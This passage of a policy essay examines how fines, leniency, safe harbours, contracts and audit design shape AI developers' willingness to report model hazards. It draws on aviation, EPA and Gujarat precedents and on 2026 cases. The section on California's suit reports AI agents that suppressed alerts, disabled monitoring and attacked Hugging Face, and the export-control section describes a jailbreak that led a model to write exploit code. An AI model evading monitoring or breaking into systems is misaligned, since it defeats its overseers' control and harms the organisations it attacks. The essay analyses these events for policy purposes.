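If concealed hazards are detected 20% of the time, a purely self-interested developer will report one only if the fine for concealment is more than four times the cost of withdrawing the model. For a popular model whose withdrawal would cost $1 billion, the fine would have to exceed $4 billion, and few governments would impose one that large. AISI and CAISI cannot fine anyone, so a developer that conceals a hazard from them faces at worst the same withdrawal it would face by reporting, and it may avoid withdrawal altogether. They can get such a developer to report only by treating reported hazards more leniently than those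 they discover themselves.

Kaplow and Shavell recommend leniency toward those who report for a different reason. If the penalty for reporting is equal to or slightly below the expected penalty for not reporting, people have as much reason as before to avoid doing harm, and the authorities save the expense of investigating those who confess. But the penalty in their analysis is a payment, and collecting less of it doesn't make the public less safe. Withdrawing an AI model, however, protects people. If the developer can fix the weakness for 15, the government gets both the report and the repair. If only withdrawal will remove the hazard, the government can't offer a cheaper response and has to rely on fines and detection.

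Some laws punish failure to report as a separate offense. Kaplow and Shavell mention an American statute on hazardous substances under which failing to report a release can lead to fines or prison, on top of any penalty for the release itself. Hit-and-run laws do the same for drivers.

### Why developers may doubt a promise of leniency

In Kaplow and Shavell's model, the authority sets the cost of reporting in advance and sticks to it, but a real government might not. Suppose it promises that a developer that reports a hazard will only have to repair it, at a cost of 10, and a developer then reports one. Officials now know that a product used by millions can help someone attack a water system. If anything goes wrong before the repair is finished, they will have to explain why they left the product on sale. Ordering a withdrawal is now safer for them, and they already have the information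 the promise was meant to obtain.

If a developer thinks there is a probability *q* that officials will break the promise and order a withdrawal, its expected cost of reporting is 10 × (1 − *q*) + 40 × *q*, or 10 + 30*q*. This exceeds 18, the expected cost of not reporting, once *q* is above about 0.27. A developer that sees a one-in-three chance of officials breaking the promise will therefore not report, even if the officials intend to keep it.

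A government can also keep its promise about one model but use what it learned to be stricter about the next. Economists call this the *ratchet effect*. In the standard example, Soviet factories that beat their targets received higher ones the following year, so managers held output back. If a developer's report leads the evaluator to demand a longer review of its next three models, and the developer loses 5 on each review, it loses 25 in total by reporting, not 10. A rival that did not report a similar hazard would avoid the longer reviews.

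An evaluator that expects to need more reports has a reason to keep its promises. But it can only make promises about what it controls, and neither AISI nor CAISI can bind a minister, a president or a state prosecutor.

A government also should not keep every promise it makes to developers. If a developer reports that its model gives working instructions for making a pathogen, the government could not defend leaving the model on sale to protect future candour. The best it can do is list in advance the hazards that will always lead to a model's withdrawal. Developers will then report those hazards less often, and the government will have to look for them itself. The list should be short and specific, because a developer could read an exception for "serious risks to public safety" as covering almost anything it might report.

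### What pilots and polluters reported

Aviation has the best-known scheme of protected reporting. In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided crashing. United had warned its own pilots but had no way to warn pilots at other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) then set up a reporting scheme, but pilots were wary of reporting their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 NASA, which has no power over pilots, began running the Aviation Safety Reporting System on the FAA's behalf.

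Pilots who send NASA a report within ten days of a violation normally escape a fine or suspension. This protection applies only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no crime or accident, and if the FAA had not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. NASA removes names before it shares a report. The FAA may not use the report for enforcement, but it can act on evidence from other sources.

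The system has received more than two million reports, so pilots evidently trust it. The total doesn't measure how many hazards they leave out, and there is no comparison group of pilots without protection. Still, the system's popularity gives some support to Pistillo and Stix's preference for sending AI warnings to bodies that are not regulators. AI developers, however, risk much more by reporting than pilots do. A pilot who reports a confusing chart loses nothing when the FAA redraws it, while a developer that reports a dangerous model may have to give it up. Removing names also works less well in a small industry, because anyone reading an anonymous account of 700 agents attacking Hugging Face would know which company had written it.

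The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has offered companies a similar bargain since the mid-1990s. Under its audit policy, a company that finds a violation through systematic checks, discloses it within 21 days and corrects it promptly can avoid the whole punitive part of the fine. A company that finds the violation some other way can still avoid 75% of that part. The EPA may recover whatever the company saved by breaking the rules.

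*Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) compiled data on disclosures under this policy and found that facilities were more likely to report their own violations if they had recently faced enforcement action or had immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. This matches Kaplow and Shavell's condition, since leniency is worth little to a company that doesn't expect to be caught.

*Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2011) found that after facilities disclosed violations, regulators shifted their attention away from them, and the facilities improved their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators treated candour as a sign of good management, which is the opposite of the ratchet effect. But because the facilities chose whether to disclose, some of the improvement may have come from managers who were already determined to clean up.

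*Big Field, Small Potatoes* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2004) assessed the policy less favorably. It found that most of the violations companies disclosed were minor, often failures of reporting or record-keeping. One would expect this, because the policy lowers the fine but not the cost of fixing the violation. The policy also excludes violations that caused serious harm or may have presented an imminent danger, much as the aviation scheme excludes accidents. Reports under both schemes therefore mostly concern lesser hazards, and are weak evidence of whether a company would disclose a problem that could end a product.

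The EPA deals with thousands of facilities, so a company can judge from many earlier cases how the agency is likely to treat a report. But there are only a handful of leading AI developers, and they have had very few cases to learn from.

### The export controls on Anthropic's models

The case they know best began on 9 June 2026, when Anthropic released two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5, the public version, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government, AISI, private testers and the company's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards in the weeks before the launch, and that none of them had found a *universal jailbreak*, a trick that unlocks a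 wide range of dangerous abilities at once. The claim that the government had approved the release rests on one unnamed person close to Anthropic, who spoke to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026).

On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, requiring a licence before any foreign national, in any country, could use either model. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees and threatened criminal and civil penalties. Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Anthropic could not reliably check its customers' nationality right away, so it switched both models off for everyone.

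Another company's warning seems to have triggered this. An analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown (Mondaq, 2026) cites public reports that a US company had told senior officials about a way around the safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) attributes the discovery to Amazon researchers. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

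Anthropic called the finding minor. It reported that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities, and that all eight models it tried could produce the same exploit code. It also objected to the process, saying that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that the government had offered only verbal evidence. It argued that withdrawing models over such narrow findings would stop nearly every new release in the industry.

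The administration blamed Anthropic's conduct for the export controls. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) quotes a senior official who said that the company's handling of vulnerabilities had damaged the government's trust. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

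Anthropic has the stronger argument on the technical question. It named the models it had compared, so others could repeat the test, and more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position. But the comparison covers only what the Amazon researchers got the model to do, so it doesn't rule out that someone could have used the same trick to get the model to do more.

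On 26 June Lutnick restored access to Mythos 5 for a group of trusted American organisations, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refused more harmless coding requests. In a letter quoted by The Indian Express (2026), Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, work with the government on future model releases, and inform it of any malicious activity. Anthropic's own list of commitments also included earlier access to models and their safeguards, prompt notice of significant jailbreaks, and computing power for government testing.

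Anthropic did not report the weakness itself, so the episode is not evidence of how the government treats a developer that reports its own weaknesses. It shows that outsiders can raise the chance of detection. If customers, partners and rivals are all probing a model, a developer might put the chance that someone exposes a given weakness at 0.5 instead of 0.2. In the running example, the developer would then expect to lose 45 by concealing the weakness and 40 by reporting it, so it would report.

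Severe penalties discourage reporting. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make a model immune to jailbreaks, so every developer will keep finding small ones. If one narrow weakness can lead to a withdrawal, a developer has good reason not to report the next one to CAISI, which belongs to the same department that sent the letter. CAISI could then lose the steady supply of minor findings it needs to notice patterns.

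How much developers should worry depends on whose account is right. If the official is right that Anthropic's reaction provoked the order, a company that responds quickly and cooperatively can expect better treatment. On Anthropic's account, months of cooperation and a joint round of testing gave it no protection. The settlement consisted of a targeted filter and some promises, which suggests that a repair might have been enough from the start, although reaching the settlement took more than two weeks of negotiation.

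A developer also couldn't have predicted the likely response from published rules. The Straits Times cites an export-control expert who said the Commerce Department had never used this power before. According to Mondaq, the department had also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote access to software as outside export controls. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada has asked a court to overturn the order. Whatever the court decides, a company can't compare the consequences of reporting and staying silent if it has no idea what the government will do.

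The pressure led to promises of more information for the government, but these promises concern jailbreaks, misuse and access to models. Anthropic did not promise to hand over the results of its own failed tests.

### California's suit against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over its agents' attack on Hugging Face and a series of other incidents. The state accuses the company of misleading the public about how safely it tests its models and of creating a public nuisance.

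The suit relies heavily on OpenAI's disclosures. NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that the suit draws on the company's publications and mentions incidents that OpenAI had begun disclosing voluntarily. According to the Associated Press's *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), Bonta cites an October report by OpenAI that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. He also cites an OpenAI research report from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise.

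The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* states that OpenAI recently told the office privately that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. That was more than the company had made public. Attorney General Bonta repeated the figure in his statement to the press, calling the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents".

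The state is also suing OpenAI for allegedly withholding information. According to the complaint, the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI denies stonewalling and says it briefed the office several times (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*).

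OpenAI's voluntary report about disabled monitoring has become part of the case against it, which might lead a lawyer at another developer to advise publishing less. But Anthropic and Meta had also disclosed break-ins by their own AI systems, and Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* describes the suit as the first by any state over such attacks, so disclosure alone had not been enough to bring a developer to court. OpenAI could hardly have kept the main incident secret either, because it says it learned of the attack from Hugging Face.

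In September, OpenAI published a policy of disclosing incidents even when their significance was uncertain. If it now stops reporting minor incidents, that will be stronger evidence of a chilling effect than anything in the complaint.

IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities named in the suit, the fines would total $400,000, which is small by OpenAI's standards. A court could count violations differently and reach a much larger total. OpenAI probably has more to fear from the state's requests for orders changing how it tests models and for the surrender of profits from unlawful conduct. No court has ruled on the claims yet.

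A lawsuit can also obtain information that a developer would not volunteer. Daniel Ho, a law professor at Stanford, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over evidence, might produce a fuller account of what happened. Myrow added that this would require the case not to settle before trial. Discovery is too slow, though, for an evaluator deciding whether a model is safe to release next month.

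### Designs for protected reporting

The risk of a lawsuit like California's can discourage a developer from reporting even when the evaluator keeps its promises. Suppose the evaluator asks only for a repair costing 10, but the developer believes there is a 0.3 chance that its report will be used in a lawsuit costing 40. Reporting then has an expected cost of 10 + 0.3 × 40 = 22, more than the 18 the developer expects to lose by concealing. If the law kept the report out of court and thereby prevented the suit, the cost of reporting would fall to 10 and the developer would report.

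*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung et al., 2024) proposes a legal safe harbour that would protect companies from liability arising from their participation in a reporting scheme. The paper pairs this with penalties for negligent or deliberate misreporting, so that a company could not gain protection by submitting a false report. Kolt did the work at Google DeepMind, where two co-authors worked, so the proposal comes partly from a company it would protect.

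The scheme would cover near misses as well as actual harm. Details of how a developer built its model would go only to governments, while information about risks and safeguards would also go to independent experts and to other developers in the scheme. Developers would have to contribute information to receive any. This gives them a reason to join but less reason to be thorough, because a company could contribute only its harmless findings and still learn from everyone else's.

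Kolt and colleagues also suggest that developers pay a deposit on joining and get it back in instalments as long as they participate in good faith. In the running example, losing the deposit would add to the fine. With a fine of 50, a developer that stood to lose a deposit of more than 110 if caught would prefer to report. Because the government would already hold the money, a voluntary scheme could use deposits without the power to impose fines. But it would be difficult to persuade developers to pay that much, and somebody would have to judge what counts as good faith.

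The narrowest kind of safe harbour forbids the evaluator to use a report as evidence for a fine, but lets it order a repair or withdrawal and act on evidence from other sources. The evaluator can still protect the public, but states and private claimants can still take action against the developer. A promise by CAISI would not stop a state attorney general, so the protection would have to be in a statute that also covered these other parties.

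The Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 protects companies that voluntarily tell the Department of Homeland Security about weaknesses in systems such as power grids. If a company does so in good faith, federal, state and local authorities and private parties may not use the submission directly in a civil case without the company's consent. The Act also exempts the submission from public-records requests. It might cover some AI hazards, such as a model's ability to break into a power grid, but it probably would not cover a biological hazard or a failed safety test.

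Exemption from public-records requests matters less than protection from lawsuits. American law already lets agencies withhold confidential business information, and the government's refusal to release any of its 30 records on the White House testing framework shows that officials are willing to keep such material private. An explicit exemption would still help, because a developer can't be sure that an agency will withhold its report or that a court will uphold that decision.

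Promises are also easier to believe if everyone knows beforehand what response each finding will bring. After the export controls, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would rate a jailbreak by how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it works for, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. A government could attach a response to each level, from a repair within a month to immediate withdrawal. It would need to set the levels itself, because the companies drafting the scale have an interest in rating their own weaknesses as minor.

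The main objection to protected reporting is that confidentiality can shield wrongdoing. A company that expected a lawsuit could file its most damaging documents as protected reports and then argue that nobody may use them. The usual answer is to protect the report but not the underlying evidence. The 2002 Act does this, so a court can still demand the original logs and emails. A statute could also exclude deliberate violations, as the aviation scheme does, and withdraw protection from a company that fails to fix the problem on time.

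Secrecy may also benefit officials. If an evaluator fails to act on a warning and a disaster follows, a confidentiality rule would hide the evaluator's failure as well as the developer's. To prevent this, the rule could give a legislative committee or an independent inspector the right to read every report, and require the evaluator to publish a summary once the developer has fixed the problem. The industry is so small that many readers would guess which company the summary described, but disclosure would do less damage after the problem was fixed.

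An organisation needs to know straight away if a model has broken into its systems, so that it can fix the vulnerability and check what the model took. A developer therefore can't expect an incident like the one at Hugging Face to be kept secret. Protected reporting is more useful for near misses and failed tests, which have no victim to notify and which an evaluator is least likely to discover on its own.

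## Who pays for testing, and governments that both fund and test

Leniency means a developer loses less by reporting bad news. A government that also buys from the developer, or funds its research, can go further and pay the developer to report it. But the same money can make the developer less candid if one poor result would end the contract. A similar problem arises when developers pay the outside organisations that test their models.

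### What governments pay

In mid-2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each to develop national security uses of AI. The department committed only about $2 million when it signed OpenAI's contract and could add more as the work went on. Even the full $200 million is a small sum for companies that take in billions of dollars a year, although a Defense Department contract may help them win other government customers.

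AISI mostly funds researchers outside the leading developers. In July 2025 it launched its Alignment Project with £15 million for research on keeping AI systems under human control, offering grants of up to £1 million and computing time. Anthropic, whose models AISI tests, was among the project's backers, as was Amazon Web Services. The British government's memorandum with OpenAI, signed the same month, covered security research with AISI, the use of AI in public services and investment in data centres. Officials who want that investment have some reason to avoid friction with OpenAI over the security research.

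### Paying for early warnings

Suppose a government pays a developer to build a safeguard that stops its model from explaining how to make a nerve agent. Six months before the deadline, the developer's own tests go badly. The government would like to know so that it can cancel the project and spend the money elsewhere. But if cancellation ends the payments, the developer is better off saying nothing and hoping the results improve.

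*Is no news bad news?* (Levitt and Snyder, 1997) models this problem. An agent decides how hard to work, then privately sees an early signal of whether the project will succeed. It reports to a principal, who can see neither the effort nor the signal but can cancel the project. Levitt and Snyder find that the principal should pay the agent most for success, less for an honest warning, and least for failure without warning.

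Suppose the developer earns 100 if the safeguard passes the government's final test and nothing if it fails. The safeguard has an 80% chance of passing after a good early signal and a 30% chance after a bad one. A developer that stays silent after a bad signal can expect to earn 30, so it must receive at least 30 for an honest warning that ends the project.

Paying developers for warnings can make them work less hard. Suppose hard work raises the chance of a good signal from 0.4 to 0.7. A good signal is worth 80 to the developer and a bad one 30, so hard work brings a gain of 0.3 × (80 − 30) = 15. If payment for warnings raises the value of a bad signal to 50, the gain falls to 0.3 × (80 − 50) = 9. A developer for which hard work costs 10 would then work hard only without the payment.

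The government might still have to pay 50, because only the developer knows how bad the signal is. Suppose the 30% is an average, with half of bad signals meaning a 10% chance of passing and half meaning a 50% chance. A developer with a 50% chance won't give up the project for less than 50.

| Payment for a warning | Who gives one after a bad signal | Developer's average earnings after a bad signal | Gain from hard work |
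|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody | 30 | 15 |
| 10 | Developers with a 10% chance | 30 | 15 |
| 30 | Developers with a 10% chance | 40 | 12 |
| 50 | All developers with a bad signal | 50 | 9 |

To hear every warning and keep the gain from hard work at 15, the government would have to raise its payments to about 167 for success and about 83 for a warning. It would spend less by paying 10, hearing only about the nearly hopeless projects, and letting the others run. Levitt and Snyder also conclude, more generally, that the principal gains by committing not to cancel some projects it expects to lose money on.

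That commitment is hard to keep once the government has the bad news. Levitt and Snyder show that without the commitment, a principal may do better not to ask for warnings at all. One solution is to let the agent decide whether to stop, with payments that make stopping worthwhile only when the prospects are poor enough. This works even if the early signal is an impression too vague to define in a contract.

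A government can let a weak safeguard project finish, since it risks only money, but it can't leave a dangerous model in use to preserve a developer's incentives. The contract should therefore let officials stop using the model at once without cancelling work on the safeguard. They could also order a second safeguard from another supplier in case the first fails. In the principal-agent model, the principal pays nothing extra for warnings if its response leaves the original project running, because the final result still shows how well the agent worked.

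Levitt and Snyder support their theory with anecdotes rather than data, and they assume that the agent cares only about the one contract. An early-warning payment from a $200 million contract would have little effect on a developer about to launch a product worth billions. Such payments are therefore better suited to work that the government commissions, such as a safeguard for a military system, than to the developer's main product.

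### Rewarding what is measured

A contract can pay only for results the government can measure, and much safety work produces no measurable results. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) considers an agent that divides its attention between several tasks. If the principal pays well for the tasks it can measure, the agent neglects the others. For example, teachers paid by their pupils' test scores may spend less time on anything that isn't tested.

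Suppose a contract pays a developer for raising its model's refusal rate on a standard list of dangerous requests. The company earns nothing when its engineers look for unfamiliar attacks, and they may find a weakness that it then has to report. It will therefore have them work on the listed requests instead. The score will rise, but the model may be just as vulnerable to new methods of attack as before.

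Holmström and Milgrom show that the principal may do better with weaker rewards, or even a fixed wage. The principal can also split the work, paying by results for the measurable tasks and a flat rate for the rest. A government could pay a team a fixed fee to look only for new weaknesses. Levitt and Snyder point out that an agent whose pay does not depend on its report has nothing to gain by hiding bad news. But it also has no financial reason to look hard. Paying for each weakness found would restore that reason, though it would probably bring in many trivial findings, much as the EPA's policy mostly attracted disclosures of minor violations.

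### What a purchase contract can require

A customer can make testing a condition of purchase, name the version it will test, and test again after each update, while AISI and CAISI can only request these things. But the customer has to ask for these terms. US government rules for buying commercial products have traditionally relied on the supplier's own quality checks, so an agency that orders a chatbot like any other office software may get no special right to examine it.

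The contract can also require the developer to list every relevant test it ran, including failed and abandoned ones, and to report new weaknesses within a fixed number of days. As in Polinsky and Shavell's model, a duty to disclose may discourage testing, so the contract should also set a minimum amount of testing. Staged payments give the customer some leverage throughout the work, because it can withhold payment until the model passes each stage. They also give the developer a reason to hide problems before each payment, so the customer needs to run its own tests at each stage, with questions the developer hasn't seen.

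Under the US False Claims Act, a company that makes a false claim for government money, either knowingly or with reckless disregard for the truth, owes three times the government's loss, plus penalties. In 2025 the defence contractor Raytheon and a company that had bought one of its businesses agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle allegations that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements in its contracts. An AI developer that falsely certified to a government customer that it had run 40 specified tests could face a similar claim. The Act is much less useful against a developer that states an opinion, such as that its model is low-risk, or that honestly reports a weak test.

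All these terms depend on the customer being willing to stop buying. If an army has built its planning software around one company's model, the company knows that cancelling would hurt the army too.

### Separating the tester from the buyer

Officials who have chosen a product, defended its cost and promised a delivery date don't want to hear that it fails. The US Congress created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to address this problem in weapons buying. The director works inside the Pentagon but outside the offices that buy weapons, and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. A major weapon can't normally go into full production until the director has reported on whether it works in realistic conditions.

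In 1985 the defence secretary cancelled the Sergeant York, an anti-aircraft gun on which the Army had spent about $1.8 billion, after it did poorly in tests that the new office had monitored. The Army's own buyers would have found it much harder to recommend writing off that much money. But a separate office still depends on officials whom its findings may embarrass. In May 2025 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, cut the office's staff by roughly half.

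The United States only partly separates testing AI models from buying them. CAISI, which tests models, belongs to the Commerce Department, and the largest military customer is the Defense Department. But the Defense Department also includes the National Security Agency, whose director decides which models the June 2026 executive order covers.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 began over the terms for selling Claude to the military. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic accepted most military uses but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. At the end of February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label meant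 for suppliers through which an adversary could sabotage military systems, and Anthropic went to court.

The testing relationship survived. CAISI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreement by May, and in the weeks before the June launch of Fable 5, the US government was among those testing the model's safeguards by attacking them. The separation between the two departments may have helped. Anthropic also had good reason to look cooperative while it was suing the government, so this is weak evidence that other developers would behave the same way. Continued access to models doesn't show whether the company became more guarded about its test records.

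The Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for refusing to change contract terms, not for an unfavourable test result, but the dispute gave both sides a stake in test results. Evidence that Claude often picked the wrong target would have supported Anthropic's limit on autonomous weapons, while evidence that it performed well would have helped the Pentagon. If testers and buyers work for the same employer, a developer has to consider how the buyers might use each finding in the next negotiation.

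Losing the contract would have cost Anthropic at most $200 million, but the designation also threatened its business with other companies that supply the military. A clause that pays a developer for early warnings is worth less if the same customer can punish the developer in ways the contract doesn't limit.

### What developers give their evaluators

Developers also give money and favours to the organisations that test them. Most of these testers are small non-profits, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), which quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian on their need for "a viable business model".

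Some testers charge developers fees. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that grades developers on safety, that it had sometimes paid private consultants for testing, with payment "not conditioned on the content of their findings". Those terms rule out paying for a particular answer, but a consultant could still expect that the company won't hire it again after a harsh report.

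An evaluator can refuse fees and still rely on the developer, as METR did when it used free access to OpenAI's models to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Transluce, another non-profit, began a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests in December 2026. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that Transluce accepts no payment, but that OpenAI pays for computing and supplies devices and office space. OpenAI also approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access.

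Access may matter more than money, because an evaluator can find another donor, but only the developer can grant access to its own systems. Transluce expects to do a fuller assessment of OpenAI in early 2027. The details are not settled, so OpenAI will have seen Transluce's first report before it decides how much access to give for the next. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes a three-tier system at Anthropic that creates a similar incentive. Evaluators in the lowest tier get limited access and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the upper tiers can publish without approval, although Anthropic may remove some details. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit in the lowest tier, is reviewing Anthropic's report on chemical and biological weapons risks, and Anthropic will consider giving it more access and freedom afterward.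 SecureBio therefore has a reason to avoid offending Anthropic, even if Anthropic judges the review fairly.

Six people at METR, which is in the top tier, have roughly the same access to Anthropic's internal systems as the company's own risk assessors. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings, and METR may publicly dispute a redaction. OpenAI places tighter limits on outside researchers. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised them "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Transluce agrees that its access isn't comparable to an employee's, and can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

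Apollo Research is sending a team of six to OpenAI for four months, on terms that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

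Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs, mainly to benefit OpenAI's own researchers. Levitt and Snyder note that outside consultants can report bad news freely because they played no part in causing it, but lose this advantage once they help to change the organisation. If Goodfire recommends a change that makes a model worse, reporting the problem will mean reporting its own mistake.

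The evaluators have published many of these restrictions, which helps readers judge how much weight a report deserves. But the developer still controls who tests its models and what the testers see.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on paying auditors differently comes from a pollution study in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state had required its more polluting factories to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visited three times, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the factory and the regulator. To keep audits honest, Gujarat let regulators disqualify auditors that filed false reports and barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years in a row.

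It wasn't enough. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while a proper one could cost 40,000. Some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test an alternative on 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. They left about half of the plants under the old system and changed four things for the rest:

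- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
- Independent engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without notice.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeat readings. The least accurate quarter earned 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

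Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took repeat readings at plants under the old system and found that auditors there had underreported pollution. For airborne dust and soot, auditors reported 7% of plants as over the legal limit, while the repeat readings put 59% over it. Auditors placed 73% of plants just under the limit, compared with 19% in the repeat readings. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the legal limit.

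Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to file such a false reading. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement didn't come from hiring better auditors. Some false reporting continued. Auditors placed 39% of plants just under the limit for dust and soot, compared with 14% in the repeat readings.

The plants under the new system also polluted less. Six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than that of the other plants. Nearly all of the reduction was in water pollution and came from the worst polluters. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this pattern to the regulator, which often threatened to close plants at more than ten times the limit or cut off their power, but seldom did so to plants slightly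 above it. Honest reports changed a plant's behaviour when they were likely to lead to a serious penalty.

The experiment tested the four changes as a package, so nobody can say exactly how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues found that reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, but they did not assign the bonus at random. They tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300. They warn that the effects might fade after two years, for instance if auditors began to collude with the colleges checking their work.

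### Copying it with a handful of developers

A central fund for paying auditors would be easy to copy for AI, because developers are few and rich and nobody would have to agree on how to measure danger. The fund would have to cover computing as well as salaries, or evaluators would still need favours from the companies they test.

Random assignment is harder, because few organisations can do the work. Suppose five are qualified, but two have recently worked for the developer and a third knows little about biology. That leaves two in the lottery, and the developer can try to stay on good terms with both. Random assignment would still remove the main weakness of Gujarat's old system, which let a company dismiss a critical auditor and hire a gentler one. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's business. An AI auditor might need several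 months to understand a developer's records, so a term of two or three years would make more sense than a new draw every year.

A second team can repeat an auditor's tests if the developer keeps an unchanged copy of each model and its test records. With only a few audits a year, repeating a fifth of the tests in every audit would be better than repeating one audit in five. If an auditor falsified ten of 200 results, a second team that repeats 40 at random has about a 90% chance of picking at least one of the ten. A government evaluator such as AISI could do these checks if it didn't do the original audit.

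Paying auditors for accuracy would be harder in AI safety than in pollution testing, because there is no agreed way to measure AI safety. Two samples from the same chimney should give nearly the same reading, but two teams that attack the same model may each find real weaknesses that the other missed. An auditor rewarded for matching a second team's results would learn to run the tests that team was likely to run. Holmström and Milgrom's argument supports paying auditors a flat fee, with the threat of losing future assignments if they invent or hide results.

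Gujarat's regulator could also act on the audit reports it read. AISI and CAISI can't, so better audits would change developers' behaviour only if ministers, customers, courts or investors responded to them.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which now includes xAI. Infosecurity Magazine lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and use, an internal team to check that the monitoring works, an independent external auditor or evaluator to check it again, and an independent board committee to oversee the other three.

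The accord is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes it as a move away from Trump's June order for government scrutiny of unreleased models.

The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some on 3 December at a meeting with the Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials whose leaders include the Pentagon's chief technology officer. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets them out:

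| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up an in-house team to watch over model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| 31 December 2026 | Say how and when it will introduce technical safety controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Adopt minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Try to convene an independent board committee to check its compliance |

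A company can meet the auditor deadline just by signing a contract, since Stan notes that the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The commitment to hold a board meeting is even weaker, because the White House statement quoted by CNA says that the companies "will aim to" hold it.

Business Standard notes that the accord does not create a common government-appointed auditor or set a single testing method. Each company therefore hires its own auditor and presumably pays it. The auditor reports to the board committee, and none of the four layers includes a report to a government body.

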